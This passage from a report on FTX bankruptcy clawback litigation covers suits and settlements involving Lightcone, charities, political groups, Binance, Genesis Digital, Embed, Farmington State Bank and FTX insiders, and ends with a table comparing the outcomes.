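Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, runs LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, and was legally a project of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit. On May 13, 2024, five FTX debtors sued both organisations, a related property company and FTX's own foundation, as PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) shows. They sought to recover about $5 million that FTX had paid between March and October 2022.

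Habryka disputed the total. He wrote that about $4 million was grants, almost all of which Lightcone had spent by the time FTX collapsed. The remaining $1 million was a deposit FTX had put up for a property purchase, and Lightcone had never owned it. The sale closed a week before the bankruptcy, and the escrow company then couldn't reach anybody at FTX to return the deposit. He said that Lightcone had offered about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in reserves, and that the debtors had refused without a counter-offer.

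The debtors complained that Lightcone had ignored their messages in 2023, and Habryka admitted that it had ignored some of them. He had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and the lawyers he interviewed told him to wait before replying. He later thought this was bad advice.

The two sides settled before the trust was created. Lightcone paid $1.7 million, more than twice its earlier offer, and also spent 15% of its FTX funding on legal fees, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. On $4 million of grants, the fees would be about $600,000, or roughly 35 cents for every dollar that creditors received.

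Lightcone didn't have $1.7 million, so the money came from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk, and an organisation connected to his giving. In return, he expects to give Lightcone half of what he otherwise would until he has held back $1.29 million.

The charities complain that they spent the money in good faith on what the donor had asked for, and must now repay it with money from other donors or other programmes. Habryka says that several judges who ruled against nonprofits in such cases have called for the law to change.

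Creditors can answer that a charity got some use out of the money, while FTX's customers got none. A commenter who debated the point with Habryka added that strong protection for recent gifts would be dangerous, because most people would rather see their money go to a favourite cause than to their creditors. The owners of a failing company would then have a strong incentive to give away all its money in the last few months.

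FTX made its grants to Lightcone and both of its grants to Goodly in roughly the last eight months before the petition date, which shows why recent gifts matter. But creditors now need the money less, because a repayment from a charity would go largely toward interest on their claims.

### The deadline of November 2024

The estate had two years from the petition date to file clawback suits, so the deadline for most of the debtors was November 11, 2024. This deadline is separate from the two-year look-back period, which determines which gifts the estate can challenge.

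The time limit for suing kept running while the debtors sent letters demanding repayment or negotiated. A recipient could agree to pause it by signing a "tolling agreement", and a charity might do so to avoid an immediate lawsuit while the two sides talked. The debtors could also have asked the court for a general extension, but they don't appear to have done so. They sued Goodly three days before the time limit expired.

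The trust was created less than two months after the deadline for filing clawback suits. It can continue the suits it inherited and sue recipients who signed tolling agreements, but it generally can't bring new clawback cases against other American charities. It may have longer to sue recipients abroad under their own countries' laws, although few small grants would justify the cost of hiring foreign lawyers.

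### The dispute over Ross Rheingans-Yoo's bonus

The trust's best-known dispute over a donation began after the bankruptcy and differed from an ordinary clawback. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former Jane Street trader, had joined FTX to help with its charitable giving. He had a bankruptcy claim for bonus pay and wanted $650,000 of it to go to 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit with ties to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. By early November 2025, the trust was fighting the donation in court, according to Law360.

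Owens ruled against the trust on January 20, 2026. She found that it had no credible basis for opposing the payment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026). Rheingans-Yoo had called the trust's opposition a bad-faith "vendetta". Owens also said the trust's efforts had harmed everyone involved, and the trust now faces sanctions, according to Sullivan's *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss* (2026).

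The dispute was over whether a creditor's claim was valid, and the money was to come out of the bankruptcy itself, unlike in an ordinary clawback. Rheingans-Yoo was also giving away his own pay, while the grants to Goodly were gifts of FTX's money. The ruling therefore gives little help to charities that received grants from FTX, and five weeks later Owens allowed most of the Goodly case to proceed.

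The trust gave notice on January 22 that it would appeal (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay*, 2026). The case reached the federal district court in Delaware the next day as number 1:26-cv-00078 (Lever, *FTX Trust To Appeal Loss On Ch. 11 Charity Claim Dispute*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Creditors will probably bear the cost of the appeal, even if the trust loses again.

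## Lawsuits against political groups, companies and insiders

### Political donations

FTX donated to both main American parties, often in the name of an executive. In February 2023 the debtors wrote privately to the politicians and groups that had received the money, asking them to return it by the end of the month and warning that they might sue anyone who refused. They added that giving the money to charity, as many politicians had already done, would not protect a recipient.

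Most organisations took years to reach agreements, according to NOTUS's *Political Committees Are Still Forfeiting Crypto Kingpins’ Tainted Contributions*. More than a dozen groups, largely aligned with the Democrats, reached theirs in November 2024. One was House Majority PAC, a "super PAC", which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It returned $6 million that month, but to the US Marshals, who handle property forfeited in criminal cases.

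This makes it hard to tell how much the bankruptcy estate itself received. The Defiant's *FTX Debtors Retrieve $14.5M of Political Donations* includes the same $6 million in the debtors' recoveries as of December 2024, along with $3 million from Senate Majority PAC. But NOTUS found that Senate Majority PAC had paid only $2 million by 2026, also to the Marshals, and still owed the rest. The $14.5 million is probably the value of the settlements rather than cash the debtors had received.

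Some groups pay the trust directly. Women Vote, the super PAC of the Democratic group EMILYs List, sent it $650,000 in April 2026 and owed another $650,000.

#### The six suits dropped in July 2025

The debtors filed 23 lawsuits on November 8, 2024, the day they sued Goodly (Fortune, 2024). Several were against political groups that had not settled. White's *Not just one bad apple* lists 14 political defendants sued that month, which had received about $40 million in total.

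The following July, the trust agreed to drop six of the political suits, which together sought about $28.75 million, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11*. Most of that money had gone to Republican-aligned groups. The terms are not public, but NOTUS names three of the defendants:

- Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, had received $3.5 million. It paid $1.05 million in August 2025.
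- Congressional Leadership Fund, its counterpart for the House of Representatives, had received $2.75 million. It paid $825,000 in July 2025.
- American Prosperity Alliance, a nonprofit linked to the former House speaker Kevin McCarthy, had received $3.2 million. It says that it has made all its payments, but not how much they came to.

The fourth was almost certainly One Nation, a conservative nonprofit that had received $15.5 million, because the other groups on White's list received too little to make up the total without it. That leaves $3.8 million for the last two. They could be American Action Network ($2.8 million) and either Working America or Voto Latino ($1 million each), or Fair Democracy ($2 million) and FWD.US ($1.8 million). Whether One Nation or the two unidentified groups paid anything is not public.

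Both super PACs paid exactly 30% of what the debtors demanded. If all six defendants settled at that rate, the suits brought in about $8.6 million, more than half of it from One Nation. House Majority PAC settled before the suits began and returned all the money.

The trust had reason to accept less because much of the money had passed through Bankman-Fried or Ryan Salame, another FTX executive. Without a settlement, the trust would have had to prove that the money still belonged to the debtors when the groups received it.

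### Companies that sold FTX their shares

Money that FTX invested in a company is harder to claw back than money it gave to a charity, because FTX received shares in return. The trust usually has to show that the shares were worth much less than FTX paid. Their value is measured on the day of the purchase, so FTX's creditors can't reverse an investment just because it later failed.

Neither White's account of the November 2024 suits nor Law360's *FTX Trading Ltd* case summaries from mid-2025 include a suit against an AI company. The debtors had no reason to sue Anthropic, since they sold their stake in it at a large profit. The AI-related defendants in White's account are nonprofits, including Goodly and Nonlinear. Nonlinear received about $570,000 for work on charity grantmaking and seems to have since moved into AI safety.

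#### Genesis Digital Assets

In September 2025 the trust sued Genesis Digital Assets, a bitcoin mining company based in Dubai, for $1.15 billion. Bitcoin miners earn new coins for running computers that process transactions. The trust also sued the company's affiliates and co-founders. It alleged that Bankman-Fried had used misappropriated money to buy several batches of the company's shares through Alameda, at heavily inflated prices, between August 2021 and April 2022.

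The purchases fell within the two-year look-back period, but the trust sued ten months after the main filing deadline. The likeliest explanation is that the defendants had signed a tolling agreement. Without one, the trust would have needed some other ground for extra time, such as concealment by the defendants, or a claim under a law with a longer limit. (Not every late suit has this problem. In July 2025 the trust sued a blockchain company for $1.3 million of tokens that FTX had bought and never received, which is a demand for its own property and not a clawback.)

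Genesis Digital asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2026, arguing among other things that it had no US offices and should not have to defend itself in a US bankruptcy court. On June 15 the trust dropped all its claims "with prejudice", so it can never bring them again, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust Drops $1.15 Billion Lawsuit Against Genesis Digital* (2026). Plaintiffs often accept that condition as part of a settlement, but neither side has announced one. The trust's lawyers did not immediately respond when Bloomberg Law asked why the trust had dropped the claims.

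The trust had already abandoned another suit it filed after the deadline. It sued AZA Finance, an African financial technology company, for $50 million in July 2025 and dropped the case in December, as Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust Ends $50 Million Suit Against African Fintech Firm* (2025) reports.

#### Embed

No judge decided whether Alameda had overpaid for Genesis Digital, but there have been rulings on similar claims in two smaller cases. Like the Goodly ruling, they came at the motion-to-dismiss stage and did not find that anyone owed money.

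The first case concerns Embed, a company that processed share trades for brokers. The parent of FTX.US paid $236.8 million for it on September 30, 2022, six weeks before the bankruptcy. The debtors alleged that FTX had accepted a $220 million valuation from Embed's founder, Michael Giles, without hiring anyone to check it. Embed had $37 million in assets and $25,000 in net revenue. FTX planned to add 10,000 accounts, but one senior employee wrote that the platform "can't really take ANY accounts". Giles got about $103 million for his shares and a $55 million bonus for staying until the sale closed. When the debtors tried to sell Embed after the bankruptcy, they received one bid, for $250,000.

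In his *Memorandum Opinion* of October 23, 2024, Judge Dorsey of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware let the constructive fraud claims continue. What people at Embed knew before the sale already suggested that FTX had overpaid, so he did not need to rely on the failed auction.

Dorsey dismissed the claims of actual fraud. The debtors' lawyers argued that FTX had bought Embed to look successful and keep its fraud going. Dorsey thought that motive might have been enough to sustain the claims, but the complaint lacked facts to support it. The complaint instead described a more ordinary motive, which was to expand FTX.US into share trading and enrich its owners. Owens was more willing to infer missing facts in the trust's favor in the Goodly case, perhaps because a crypto exchange has a more obvious business reason to buy a brokerage than to fund an AI nonprofit.

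Dorsey also dismissed a preference claim over Giles's bonus. The bonus became due on the day FTX paid it, so there was no earlier debt to repay.

#### Farmington State Bank

In February 2022, one of the debtors, formerly called Alameda Ventures, paid $11.5 million for about 10% of FBH, a holding company. FBH's only asset was Farmington State Bank (later renamed Moonstone), which had a single branch in a small farming town in Washington State. The bank was worth about $5.7 million, but the price implied that FBH was worth $115 million. FBH's owner, Jean Chalopin, also had a controlling interest in the group behind Deltec, a Bahamian bank that FTX used heavily.

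Farmington planned to serve crypto companies and changed its business without the approval it needed from regulators. In 2023 a Federal Reserve enforcement action required the bank to wind down, which made FTX's investment worthless.

Owens dismissed the trust's suit in a *Memorandum Order* of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware on November 25, 2025. The trust had compared the price with the bank's value at the time, but acknowledged that FTX was paying for a share in the bank's future as a crypto bank. Under the case law, an investment has some value if it has a chance of making money. The trust had not alleged that this one was hopeless from the start, and the Federal Reserve's action came too late to prove that it was. Owens also rejected the claims against Chalopin personally, because the trust had not shown that he benefited from the payment except as owner of the company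 that received it.

The trust then rewrote its complaint to allege that the investment had little or no chance of a profit and was effectively a gift to a longtime business partner. Owens let the case against FBH go ahead on that basis in the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order on Motion to Amend*, dated March 6, 2026. The bank is no longer a defendant. Owens did not let the trust bring back its claims against Chalopin. The trust had admitted that those claims would fail under her earlier reasoning, but it wanted to preserve them for an appeal.

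### Binance and the $1.76 billion buyback

Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, was an early investor in FTX. In 2019 Binance and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, bought 20% of FTX Trading for $18.3 million. They and two Binance executives later acquired 18.4% of FTX.US's parent for two dollars. In July 2021 FTX bought back all these shares for cryptocurrency worth about $1.76 billion, roughly 96 times what they had cost. (The court elsewhere gives the value of the coins as $1.46 billion.)

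The trust alleges that Alameda could not afford the coins it provided. A balance sheet from just before the deal put Alameda's net worth at about minus $2.7 billion. When Caroline Ellison, an Alameda executive, warned Bankman-Fried that the company was short of money, he allegedly told Alameda to take about $1 billion from FTX customers' deposits.

On July 24, 2026, Owens let the clawback claims against Binance and Zhao proceed but dismissed the rest of the case (US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, *Opinion and Order Regarding Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss the Complaint*). If the trust won all $1.76 billion, it would recover about a sixth of the total creditor payments it had announced by the end of July.

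#### What Owens allowed

The trust connected this deal to the fraud better than the debtors had with Embed. It alleged that Bankman-Fried insisted on the buyback after hearing that Alameda couldn't pay for it, then told a reporter that the money had come entirely from Alameda, which "had a good last year". Owens found that this could be direct evidence that Bankman-Fried meant to hide FTX's insolvency. Binance replied that Zhao simply wanted to part ways with a rival, but that wouldn't explain Bankman-Fried's motives.

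The constructive fraud claim is based on the argument that FTX's shares were worthless because the company was insolvent. Binance says FTX paid the market price. Outside investors' $18 billion valuation of FTX that same month supports this, but those investors did not know that customers' deposits were missing. The case may therefore depend on whether the court values the shares at what a deceived market would have paid or at what they were really worth.

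Binance also argued that this was a foreign deal between foreign companies, but Owens found enough American connections for now. Binance had sold shares in an American company, negotiated with American lawyers and asked to be paid mostly in BUSD, a digital coin issued by a New York trust company. Although the sale contracts required arbitration, Owens refused to order it because clawback claims exist for the benefit of creditors, who had never agreed to arbitrate.

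The "safe harbour" in section 546(e) of the Bankruptcy Code could still seriously weaken the trust's case. It protects many payments for securities that involve a bank or a large financial firm. Binance says that Alameda was big enough to qualify, but Owens found its evidence too vague. The safe harbour does not cover actual fraud claims under section 548, so part of the Binance case would survive even if the defence succeeded. The Embed and Farmington suits have only constructive fraud claims left, so the defence could end them.

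#### What she cut

The trust also sought damages for Zhao's and Binance's tweets in November 2022. Zhao had announced that Binance would sell its holdings of FTT, FTX's own token, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. Binance then agreed to buy FTX, subject to checks, but pulled out about a day later. The trust called the tweets false and said they had destroyed value that creditors could otherwise have recovered.

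Owens dismissed these claims under a doctrine called *in pari delicto*, which bars a party from suing over harm that its own wrongdoing substantially caused. In her view, FTX was already failing because of a $9 billion shortfall when the tweets appeared.

The trust objected that this was unfair to FTX's innocent creditors. But when the trust sues for harm done to FTX, it stands in FTX's place, and the law treats Bankman-Fried's fraud as the company's own. Binance did not raise the doctrine against the clawback claims.

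Owens also dismissed all claims against the two Binance executives, Samuel Wenjun Lim and Dinghua Xiao. They had held some of the shares in name only, and the trust did not allege that they had kept any of the money.

### Salame and Bankman-Fried's parents

Salame helped run FTX's Bahamian subsidiary, and many of the donations to Republican groups passed through him. He pleaded guilty in 2023 to charges that included illegal political contributions, and a judge sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison. In their civil suit, the debtors alleged that he had received nearly $100 million in misappropriated funds. They also accused him of continuing to spend FTX's money after the bankruptcy, including on two flats, one in Portugal.

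On June 27, 2025, the bankruptcy court approved an order barring Salame from disposing of up to $6 million in assets. The order protects money the trust might win later but is not a finding that he owes it. No final judgment or settlement appears to have followed. White doubts that he has much left after his restitution in the criminal case. His wife, a former Republican congressional candidate, faces trial in the spring over claims that she conspired with him to take illegal campaign money from FTX, according to Law360's *FTX Exec's Wife Headed For Spring Campaign Finance Trial*.

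The debtors sued Bankman-Fried's parents, Joseph Bankman and Barbara Fried, in September 2023, alleging that the couple had received a $10 million gift and a Bahamian property valued at $16 million. The debtors also alleged that Fried had advised her son and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, to hide the source of campaign donations, according to a creditor's account of the filings, reported in EconoTimes' *FTX Creditor Sunil Says Court Filings Allege Parents Involved in Campaign Donations*. No court has found these claims to be true, and prosecutors have never publicly charged either parent.

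Protos' *FTX dropped lawsuit against Allan Bankman and Barbara Fried* describes a settlement of that suit and its dismissal "without prejudice", in a filing apparently from February 2025. The settlement terms are not public. A dismissal without prejudice normally lets a plaintiff sue again, but the deadline for new clawback suits had already passed, so the trust could probably do so only if Bankman and Fried had agreed to extend it.

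Sam Trabucco, a former co-chief executive of Alameda, agreed to give the debtors two San Francisco apartments that had cost $8.7 million and a yacht that had cost $2.5 million, and the court approved the deal in December 2024, Law360 reported.

### The cases compared

| Defendant | Sum sought | Legal theory | Result | Money known to have been recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Leadership Fund | $3.5 million | Fraudulent transfer (donations) | Dropped, July 2025 | $1.05 million |
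| Congressional Leadership Fund | $2.75 million | Fraudulent transfer (donations) | Dropped, July 2025 | $825,000 |
| American Prosperity Alliance | $3.2 million | Fraudulent transfer (donations) | Dropped, July 2025 | Paid, but sum not public |
| One Nation (inferred) and two unidentified groups | About $19.3 million | Fraudulent transfer (donations) | Dropped, July 2025 | Not public |
| Genesis Digital Assets | $1.15 billion | Fraudulent transfer (overpriced shares) | Dropped with prejudice, June 2026 | None known |
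| AZA Finance | $50 million | Alleged scheme to defraud FTX | Dropped, December 2025 | None known |
| Giles and other sellers of Embed | About $237 million, plus bonuses | Actual and constructive fraud; preference | Only constructive fraud claims survived the October 2024 ruling | None known |
| FBH (Farmington State Bank) | $11.5 million | Constructive fraud | Allowed to proceed, March 2026 | None known |
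| Binance and Zhao | $1.76 billion, plus damages | Actual and constructive fraud; claims over tweets | Clawback claims proceed; tweet claims dismissed, July 2026 | None known |
| Ryan Salame | Nearly $100 million allegedly received | Clawback of misappropriated funds | No final outcome known; up to $6 million in assets frozen | None known |
| Joseph Bankman and Barbara Fried | $10 million gift and $16 million property alleged | Clawback of gifts and property | Dismissed without prejudice; reportedly settled | Not public |
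| Sam Trabucco | Unclear | Clawback | Settled, December 2024 | Apartments and a yacht bought for $11.2 million |
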